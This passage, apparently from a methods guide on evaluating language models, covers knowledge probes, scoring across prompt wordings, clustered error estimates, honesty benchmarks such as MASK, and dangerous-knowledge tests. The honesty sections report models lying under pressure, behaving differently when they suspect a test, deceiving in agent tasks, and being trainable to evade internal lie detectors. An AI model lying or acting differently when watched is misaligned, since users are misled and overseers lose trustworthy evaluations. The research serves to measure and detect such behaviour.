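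| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually write "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best method based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

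For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck, because if a question has only five different wrong answers, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of putting the right one first. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

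### Brittle knowledge or brittle access

These results suggest two explanations for a model that answers one wording of a question correctly and fails on another. Haller and colleagues argue that the knowledge is brittle because the model learned it in a form tied to particular wordings. Alternatively, the knowledge may be intact, but the model fails to retrieve it for some questions. Gekhman and colleagues' results fit this second explanation, as do those of Janeiro and colleagues on reworded answer options.

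Calderon and colleagues found evidence of brittle access in much larger models. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from popular ones (99.5%). But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it hadn't encoded. If reasoning only improved guessing, the two rates should have been closer.

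Haller and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence for brittle knowledge than it first appears. A model stores what it learned in its weights, which don't change with the question, but a probe reads activations, which depend on both the weights and the text. When the text has a punctuation mark every five characters, the model may fail to recognize the words even if it knows the fact. The researchers acknowledge that such noise is unrealistic and that natural rewordings would be a better test, though harder to produce automatically. An evaluator could also ask the model to restore the damaged text and probe only the statements it restores correctly.

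Gekhman and colleagues' results don't show that knowledge is independent of wording either. Their definition of knowledge averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they tested only one to save resources. A fact that counts as hidden knowledge under that wording could be absent under another.

Each explanation is probably right for some facts. Brittle knowledge fits Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person, where even probes mostly failed to recover the facts. For the large models and encyclopedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, failed access explains more of the errors. If more reasoning or a different prompt brings out the answer, the problem was access. Failing to find such a prompt doesn't prove the knowledge is missing.

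### What a probe can learn instead

A probe can also achieve a high AUC by detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it might detect that a statement is "true and commonly believed", or true and written in the style of Wikipedia. These properties coincide with truth in most sets of statements that researchers can label with confidence. They also compare a probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate but aren't the uncle's beliefs. Likewise, a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers.

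Probes can also pick up simple cues in a question. If a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe can predict which answers will be wrong by detecting recent dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, topic, length and keywords. Only the probe's advantage over that classifier is evidence of information inside the model.

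The answer can contain cues too. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, down from 0.96. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion looked by itself. In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe reached only 0.82.

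### When probing is worth the access

Probing requires the model's activations, so outside evaluators can use it on open models but usually not on commercial ones unless the developer gives them special access. It also requires labeled examples and a search for the right layer. Output probabilities are easier to get, and they often contain most of the same information. Villuri and colleagues compared the two on their logic problems, using three sizes of Qwen3:

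| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model must choose yes or no | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC from the probabilities of yes and no | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC from a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for every conclusion, but the difference was larger for valid ones. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised the model's accuracy to 81% without access to activations. In the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, P(True) did as well as the probe, but Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat P(True).

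An evaluator should therefore try P(True) and an adjusted cutoff before training a probe. If the service doesn't provide probabilities but lets the evaluator start the model's answer, the evaluator can supply the first token of the correct answer and see whether the model can complete it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses this method to detect failures of recall, and compares the results with those from equally probable first tokens of wrong answers.

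A probe is most useful when there is reason to think the output hides something the model has computed, and when the probe beats both the output probabilities and a classifier based on the visible text. Even then, it shouldn't be the only evidence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can be trained to evade the kind of internal readout the paper proposes, and recommends combining that readout with other checks.

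## Combining many wordings into one result

Most outside evaluators can't read a model's activations, so they have to judge what it knows from its answers. If they asked each question in several wordings, they have a grid of right and wrong answers to reduce to one or two numbers. In this invented grid, a model answers five questions, each with the same three instruction templates:

| Question | Template A | Template B | Template C |
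|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% |

An evaluator could report any of these scores:

| Summary | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Right in at least one wording | 100% | Whether the model has the knowledge at all |
| Best wording | 80% | Performance in an application with one well-chosen prompt |
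| Average | 60% | Typical use, by people who phrase things differently |
| Worst wording | 40% | Performance for a user with an unlucky phrasing |
| Right in every wording | 20% | Reliability |

The scores always fall in this order, apart from ties. For example, a question that the model gets right in every wording counts toward every column, so the last score can't be higher than the worst column's score.

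The best and worst wordings are meaningful only when each column applies the same change to every question, as a template does. If a language model wrote three separate paraphrases of each question, the first paraphrase of one question doesn't correspond to the first paraphrase of the next, so the evaluator should report only the other three summaries.

The number of wordings also affects the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in all of them. Extra wordings can never lower the first share or raise the second, so these scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets at least one of three wordings right 58% of the time, and at least one of five 76% of the time. To keep lucky guesses out of the at-least-one score, an evaluator can remove the answer options, or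 repeat each wording and count it as right only if most of the repeats are right.

### From one prompt to a hundred

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that the way to combine scores from different wordings should depend on the purpose of the test. The main benchmarks at the time used a single instruction for each task. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword these instructions into about 5,000 versions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place when ranked by their best instruction, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all the instructions.

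Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score for developers who are building an application around one fixed instruction, and the average for developers who are presenting a new model. For products such as chatbots, they combine the two:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

The invented grid gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. They also advise developers to confirm the best instruction on new questions, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If 200 instructions all had a true accuracy of 50%, and each were tested on its own random set of 100 questions, the highest score would be about 64%.

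The models in this study are old, and most of the tasks used exact string matching. Hua and colleagues later found that strict grading accounts for part of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

Running hundreds of templates on every question is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs each template on a small share of the questions and estimates the remaining results. Its simplest version assumes that

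P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is how well the template suits the model, and β is how hard the question is. A template with θ = 2 and a question with β = 1 give a 73% probability of a correct answer. With 100 templates on MMLU, the method produced accurate estimates from the number of evaluations needed to run the test with two templates, or 2% of the full grid.

The output is a distribution of scores across the templates. Polo and colleagues treat the 5th percentile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get, the median as typical performance, and the 95th percentile as what an expert could achieve. The simple version assumes that a better template helps on every question. This works for estimating each template's average, but it can't identify which questions a model stops answering correctly when the wording changes. Measuring reliability still requires several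 real answers to the same question.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a recent test from Google DeepMind, uses the strictest of the summaries, measuring whether models get questions right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people and form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). More than half of the questions include an image. For example, one shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

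To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, for 16 right answers. The five best of the 18 models got 96–98% of answers right on a single try. All five scored 100% by a lenient count, which credits a family if the model solves it at least once. By the strict 16-answer count, they passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and passed 92.4% of families. The weakest of the 18 passed only 18.6%.

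If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would have passed about 0.978^16 = 70% of the families. It passed far more than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. This suggests that the model has trouble with particular questions rather than making random errors.

Most of the remaining errors have little to do with wording. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, including misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. The variants can also change the objects in a question, so failing a family of variants doesn't show that rewording was the cause.

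Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% figure doesn't estimate how reliably models answer everyday questions in general. At least three of four human raters answered each original correctly, and Faisal gives the raters' average accuracy as 90.8% on a single attempt. This human average is comparable with the models' single-try scores, but not with a measure that requires 16 right answers.

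### Consistent answers can be wrong

Some evaluators measure only whether a model's answers agree with each other, which doesn't require an answer key. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave models seven altered versions of each mathematics problem, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation. Seven versions form 21 pairs, so they calculated

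consistency = pairs with the same answer / 21

The right answer doesn't appear in this formula, so BERT-large's repeated wrong answer about Yahoo! Messenger would get a perfect score of 1.

Two of the paper's examples from Qwen3-8B show how consistency and correctness can differ. On an easy algebra problem, the model got the original version wrong but answered all seven altered versions correctly. Its consistency was 1, although an ordinary benchmark would have marked the problem wrong. On a harder problem, it correctly answered E to the original. It then answered E to two altered versions and A to three, and gave no readable answer to the other two. Of the 21 possible pairs of altered versions, one pair matched on E and three matched on A, for a consistency of 4/21, or 0.19. Taking the most common answer from the altered versions would have replaced the correct E with an incorrect A.

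Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. On two sets of mathematics problems, it correlated with the share of other models that got the problem wrong (0.53 and 0.56). The correlation also held among problems the model itself had answered correctly (0.42 and 0.55), so inconsistency can help identify right answers worth rechecking.

An evaluator with an answer key can report both the share of questions the model gets right in every wording and the share where it gives the same wrong answer in every wording. Giving the same wrong answer every time suggests a stable mistake, which further rewording is unlikely to fix.

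### Five wordings are not five questions

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions in five wordings each, and the model gets 70% of the 1,000 answers right. The usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points

This wrongly treats five answers to the same question as independent. The within-item correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the answers tend to be right or wrong together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters (here, questions). The answers are independent if ρ is 0, and five wordings provide no more information than one if ρ is 1.

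The standard correction is called the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to families of paraphrased prompts:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wordings. With a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 1,000 answers carry as much information as 1,000 / 4.2 = 238 independent ones, and the standard error is √(0.21 / 238), or 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%, instead of 67% to 73%.

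An evaluator can get the same result without estimating ρ. They average the five grades for each question, then divide the standard deviation of the 200 averages by √200. In this example the standard deviation would be 0.42, which again gives 3.0 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended clustered standard errors of this kind for related questions, such as several about one passage. Current tools often use a bootstrap instead. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the score each time, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Humanity's First Exam does the same with its families, using 10,000 draws. These methods need enough clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum for clustered standard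 errors, which tend to be too small with fewer.

The same calculation shows how to spend a budget of 1,000 answers, again with 70% accuracy and a ρ of 0.8:

| Questions | Wordings of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 points |

New questions make an average much more precise than new wordings do. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points with one wording each, and adding wordings can never bring it below 2.9. An evaluator can still cover many wordings by choosing one at random for each question, as Mizrahi and colleagues did to save money when testing OpenAI's models. Asking the same question in several wordings is worthwhile for measuring reliability, and a random subset of the questions may be enough for that.

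When questions share templates, these standard errors apply only to the templates tested. Scores may differ with other templates, and adding questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The evaluator can show this uncertainty by reporting the score for each template.

### Checking the design against something outside it

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Comparing a grader's marks with human grades is a strong check on whether it marks answers correctly, and answer matching did well on this check. But this check can't show whether the questions measure anything useful. Training models on known facts is a more direct test of whether a score tracks knowledge, though researchers have mostly done this with small models.

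Another option is to compare a test's ranking of models with users' preferences. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) did this for 31 models, using ordinary multiple-choice scoring and six alternatives from education research. In one alternative, called answer until correct, the evaluator tells the model when it is wrong and lets it try again. With four options, the right answer earns 1 point on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the fourth.

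The researchers also reworded the ordinary prompt to see how much wording alone would change the ranking. Four of the six alternatives consistently changed it more than rewording did. Answer until correct often gave the ranking closest to the one on LLM Arena, where users vote on models' responses.

This is moderate evidence that the scheme helps predict which models people like, but weak evidence about knowledge. Users may prefer a response for its tone and may not know whether it is correct. The 31 models also come from only ten families, and a comparison of rankings treats each model as a single observation, so some of the advantage over the other schemes could be chance. The scheme also takes more computation, because a model may need several turns per question.

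Performance on real tasks is the strongest criterion when the evaluator cares about those tasks. The evaluator would run a range of models on both the test and the tasks, then check whether the test scores predict the task results. Task performance is a weaker criterion for knowledge alone, because a model can know every relevant fact and still fail at planning or using tools. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) describes a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which popular models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries. Such low scores don't show how much of the failure came from missing knowledge.

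### What to report

A report on a test with several wordings should state:

- the number of questions, wordings per question and repeats per wording
- who or what wrote the wordings, how the evaluator checked them, and how many failed the check
- whether the wordings differ in the instructions, the question or the answer options
- the scoring method, the sampling settings and the treatment of unreadable answers
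- the main summary, chosen before seeing the results, with the average next to it
- the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every wording
- the standard error, calculated over questions rather than individual answers
- any outside criterion, and the number of models in the comparison

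## Testing honesty

A model is truthful when it says what is true, and honest when it says what it believes. For example, astronauts can't see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye. A model that says they can is wrong but honest if it believes this popular myth, but it is lying if it knows better and repeats the myth to please a travel company.

An evaluator can test truthfulness by comparing a model's statements with the facts, but to test honesty, the evaluator has to find out what the model believes and then see whether it says something else when it has a reason to. A poorly worded question can mislead the evaluator about what the model believes, and the wording of a scenario can change the model's answer even when the model has no reason to lie.

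Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present truthfulness scores as evidence of honesty. This can make a model appear more honest when it has only learned more facts.

### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

The current version of TruthfulQA, the best-known truthfulness benchmark, pairs each question about a common misconception with one right and one wrong answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones. They measured six features of each of the 1,580 answers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, its share of hedging words such as "probably", its length, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. They then trained a simple classifier on these features, without giving it the questions.

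The classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and had an AUC of 0.715. Most of the signal came from negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592. This pattern is only partly a drafting flaw, because the truth about a superstition is often that nothing happens. But a model that simply prefers negative answers still gets credit for truthfulness.

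Namjoo and colleagues' remedy, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. It gives each pair a score:

b = the sum of |β| × |Δz| over the features where the pair follows the overall pattern

β is the weight the classifier gives a feature, and Δz is the difference between the right and wrong answers on that feature, in standard deviations. Suppose negations have a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.2, and right answers tend to have more negations and more words. If a pair's right answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations but is shorter than the wrong one, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Length adds nothing because right answers tend to be longer, and this one is shorter.

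The program removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier, and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any removed pairs that don't push the AUC above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%.

For 14 open models, the ranking on the cleaned set had a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on the full benchmark. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the difference could be chance. The researchers don't report how much each model's score changed, so the result doesn't show how many points any model had gained from the cues.

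Pruning also changed the test's mix of topics. It kept 78 of 100 pairs in the general "Misconceptions" category but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 3 of 16 on nutrition. Other cues may also remain. Namjoo and colleagues note that Chandak and colleagues had trained a classifier on the answer options alone, and it reached 83% on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA.

The cues can also mislead probes meant to detect truth. The researchers trained nine probes on TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so the false answers contained the negations and hedges. The probe based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Training on the cleaned benchmark significantly improved five of the nine probes on the reversed pairs, but didn't significantly change any probe's score on ordinary new questions.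 It is worth checking whether a truthfulness probe trained on TruthfulQA is mainly detecting negation.

### One model, four results on HaluEval

HaluEval, another common benchmark, pairs correct answers with invented but plausible ones. Namjoo and colleagues' six features separated the two kinds almost perfectly in its question-answering part (AUC 0.973). The correct answers average 2.3 words and the invented ones 11.2.

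Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, used HaluEval to study compression. They tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters before and after storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory. For one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the effect on accuracy depended on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy after compression |
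|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, total log-probability | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 points |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

Part of the explanation is that compression changed how often models chose whichever answer came first. Before compression, the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% when the correct answer was first and 0.5% when it was second. But position can't explain everything, since SmolLM2-1.7B still lost 7.3 points when both orders counted equally. The large difference in answer length may also contribute, because averaging log-probabilities treats long answers differently from adding them.

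Across all the models and tests, the changes measured by cloze and lettered scoring had a correlation of 0.10. The correlation could have reached about 0.77 if random noise were the only source of disagreement. An evaluator who used only one of these scoring rules could have reported that compression made SmolLM2-1.7B either more or less truthful, depending on the rule.

### How MASK tests for lies

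MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built, tests honesty directly. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each one concerns a proposition that the model might lie about, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, or what the rate was. The test proceeds in four steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, a scenario that gives it a reason to make a false statement.
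2. In separate conversations, the model gets a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no claim, it also gets two indirect questions on related details.
3. Another model reads each response and records which version of the proposition it supports, if any.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the answers to the neutral questions. If they conflict, it records a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief", and if it avoids the question under pressure, the program records an evasion. Neither counts as a lie.

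The program separately compares the model's belief with the true answer to measure accuracy. Of the ten prominent models that Ren and colleagues highlight, Grok 2 lied most often (63.0% of examples) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). Models trained with more computation were more accurate but not more honest. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

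When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied in any run, GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. They did not test the effect of rewording the scenario.

### Lies, missing beliefs and changed beliefs

MASK can err in both directions when a model's answers depend on wording. Suppose a model knows that the poverty rate was above 5% and says so three times, but misunderstands one of the indirect questions and then lies under pressure. MASK records no belief for the model, so it doesn't count the lie.

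If a model gives the same answer to all the neutral questions, but the unfamiliar wording of the pressure prompt leads it to recall a different one, MASK records a lie even though the model may not have responded to the pressure. This error is more likely for numerical propositions because MASK checks their consistency only by repeating the same question, without asking indirect ones.

The first error makes models with little stable knowledge look honest. Llama 3.2 1B lied on only 13.1% of examples, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was clearly honest on only 13.9%. On the other 73%, it had no consistent belief or avoided the question. Among answers that were clearly lies or clearly honest, Llama lied 49% of the time and Claude 36%. When Ren and colleagues reran their analysis without the no-belief cases, they found a weaker link between more training computation and less honesty.

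The size of the second error is harder to estimate. It is unlikely to explain a false article that a model writes because the prompt asks for disinformation, but it is more plausible when the model has to recall a statistic. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the finding that the statements contradicted the model's usual answers. But a model that had misremembered a number because of the wording could also recognize the mistake afterwards, so this check can't be used to distinguish lies from memory errors.

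Scenarios can also change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. They argue that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was honest.

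In MASK scenarios, the same instruction almost always made Gemini go back to its own identity, which suggests it had been playing a part. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The reply would count as a lie under MASK, but it's unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

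*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a stricter test of belief. The researchers sample five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discard any question it gets wrong. This filter gives better evidence that the model knows the fact, but it excludes false beliefs, which a model can also misreport.

### Telling refusals from lies

A model under pressure can lie, tell the truth or decline to answer, so an honesty test also needs a reliable way to recognize refusals. Abbas and colleagues examined a common method that searches the first 200 characters of a response for typical refusal phrases. When they tested it on responses to harmful requests, it found only 33.3% of the refusals that two people had labeled. It missed some because they contained a curly apostrophe where the phrase list had a straight one, and others because the model wrote a long introduction before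 declining.

The researchers had deliberately included 20 responses with these two problems. The detector found 60.0% of the refusals in the remaining responses. Correcting the apostrophes and searching the whole response raised the figure for the full sample to 80.0%. WildGuard, a language model trained for this kind of labeling, reached 95.2% on nearly the same responses.

Errors like these matter most when they differ between the conditions being compared. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after compression, but the detector finds 80% of its refusals before and 70% after because the phrasing has changed. With no false alarms, the measured refusal rate falls from 48% to 42%, although the model refuses just as often. In the actual experiment, the corrected detector showed a 4.7-point drop in refusals after 4-bit compression, while an estimate calibrated with human labels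 showed a drop of 3.6 points.

### Questions about opinions

Some evaluators use "belief" to mean a model's opinions or values, which have no answer key. In July 2026, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three factual tests with three surveys of political and social attitudes. They changed the prompts in seven ways and gave them to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Consistency is the share of variants that produce a model's most common answer to a question:

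| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The option-order figures look too low. A model that answers most factual questions correctly in every order would score well above 0.485. The researchers explain how they matched substituted labels to the original options, but are less clear about how they matched reordered options. If they compared letters instead of the options' content, a perfectly consistent model would appear to change its answers. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.910 for factual answers and 0.863 for opinions, so opinions are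 still less stable, but the gap is smaller. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" also counts as a full change of answer, which may exaggerate the gap.

MASK avoids this problem by leaving out subjective and widely debated claims. To test whether a model hides its opinions, an evaluator would first have to show that the model gives the same opinion however the question is worded.

### Scenarios that look like tests

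Knowing what a model believes doesn't help test its honesty if the model treats the scenario as an exercise. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts, the instructions that set up a scenario, looked like ones they would meet in real use. Most rated them much less plausible than real developers' prompts. When asked to guess the job of the prompts' author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that the author was an AI safety researcher. Asking about plausibility could itself raise suspicion, although the question about the author's job was less leading.

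In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) reworded 371 role-play prompts to look more like real use. Across six models, honest answers rose by an average of 12.6 points and refusals by 12.8, while deceptive answers fell by 25.5. The models were more deceptive with the test-like wording, which runs against the paper's opening warning that benchmarks often overestimate how trustworthy models are.

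The rewording may also have changed the task. In the paper's example, the original prompt has the model play an employee who wants to spread rumors about a rival, and a colleague asks it a question. In the new version, a user who wants to spread the rumors asks the model for advice. Declining to help with a real person's plan is different from breaking character in a story, so we can't confidently attribute the whole change to the model recognizing a test.

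More recent work controls the wording better but measures responses to harmful requests, not lies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on the same requests with different framings. Models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% when the prompt presented the situation as real, and 13.2% when it said the response would be graded. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Repeating identical harmless prompts changed the rate by an average of only 0.14 points, so ordinary variation can't explain these differences. But the "real" and "graded" framings both lowered compliance, which suggests that some models respond to any sign that the answer matters.

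Researchers also look for signs that a model has recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes could distinguish MASK prompts from real conversations in six open models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK gave no sign that the model had recognized a test. The absence of such signs is therefore weak evidence that a model took the scenario to be real.

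The probes may partly detect format, though. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found this problem in probes on Llama 3.1 8B. In Nayan and colleagues' study, models themselves were also worse at recognizing evaluations without telltale benchmark formatting. The best AUC fell from 0.714 to 0.622.

Recognizing a test doesn't always change behavior. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. About 26% suspected that the situation was constructed, but they deceived about as often as the others. Knowing what an evaluator wants can affect behavior more than knowing that there is an evaluation. *HarvestBench* (2026) measured whether models playing a game would avoid running over animals. Telling Claude Sonnet that it was being evaluated lowered its rate of killing animals from 19% to 10%, but had no significant effect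 on Claude Haiku. Telling the models that animal treatment counted toward the score lowered both rates below 1%.

### Building a test that survives rewording

An honesty test needs a control scenario with the same setting and question but no reason to lie. For the Great Wall question, the prompts could be:

| Prompt | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The question alone, in five wordings | Find out what the model believes |
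| Control | A travel company's assistant gets the question from a customer | Measure the effect of the setting |
| Pressure | The same, plus a sentence saying that the company's brochure promises the view and that corrections lose bookings | Measure the effect of the reason to lie |
| Follow-up | The neutral question again, after the role has ended | Check whether the scenario changed the belief |

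Suppose the model has a stable belief about 300 facts. It contradicts that belief on 90 of them (30%) under pressure to lie and on 24 (8%) in the control. The pressure then accounts for about 22 percentage points, and the evaluator can test the difference with McNemar's test. Without the control, the 8% would also have counted as lies.

The cutoff for a stable belief also affects the result. Requiring the same answer in all five wordings excludes facts that the model knows but doesn't recall reliably, while accepting four out of five includes some unstable answers. The evaluator can calculate the lie rate both ways, and a large difference would mean that unstable recall is affecting the result. Reporting the share of facts with no stable belief alongside the lie rate keeps a model with little knowledge from being mistaken for an honest one.

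The control and pressure prompts need rewording too, always as a pair. Some versions should resemble ordinary use, but all must keep the same speaker, task and person who would be misled. Telling the model that the conversation is real isn't enough. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still said they were being evaluated 15–55% of the time, depending on the style of the prompt. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a better method, in which the evaluator takes a record of real use and adds the test question at the end.

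The evaluator should report the control and pressure results separately for each model. *DecepEval* (2026) compared nine leading models with and without inducements to deceive. It found that some models with low rates of deception in the neutral condition became much more deceptive under inducement, enough to reverse rankings. People should also grade a sample of responses from each condition to check that the automatic grader recognizes lies and refusals equally well in both.

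This design still misses a model that gives the same false answer to the neutral questions, because the lie then looks like a mistaken belief. An evaluator who suspects this can give the model a task that requires the fact without asking for it, and see which answer the model relies on. For example, the task could be to choose what an astronaut on the Moon could photograph without a zoom lens.

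## Testing for dangerous knowledge

Some evaluators test models for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Researchers use the same tests to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model or kept the model from learning it. Publishing questions about how to do harm would be dangerous, so the public tests cover related subjects that are harmless in themselves.

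### Two errors with different costs

If a score overstates a model's knowledge, the developer may needlessly withhold a useful model or train it to refuse ordinary biology questions. Understating the knowledge hides a risk and usually does more harm. That error can't be undone once the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose a developer believes there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model costs R, and failing to restrict a dangerous one costs M. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

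p × M > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + M)

If missing a risk is 19 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, the developer should restrict the model whenever p is above 5%. Some developers already act without waiting for proof. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic, which activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the company "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

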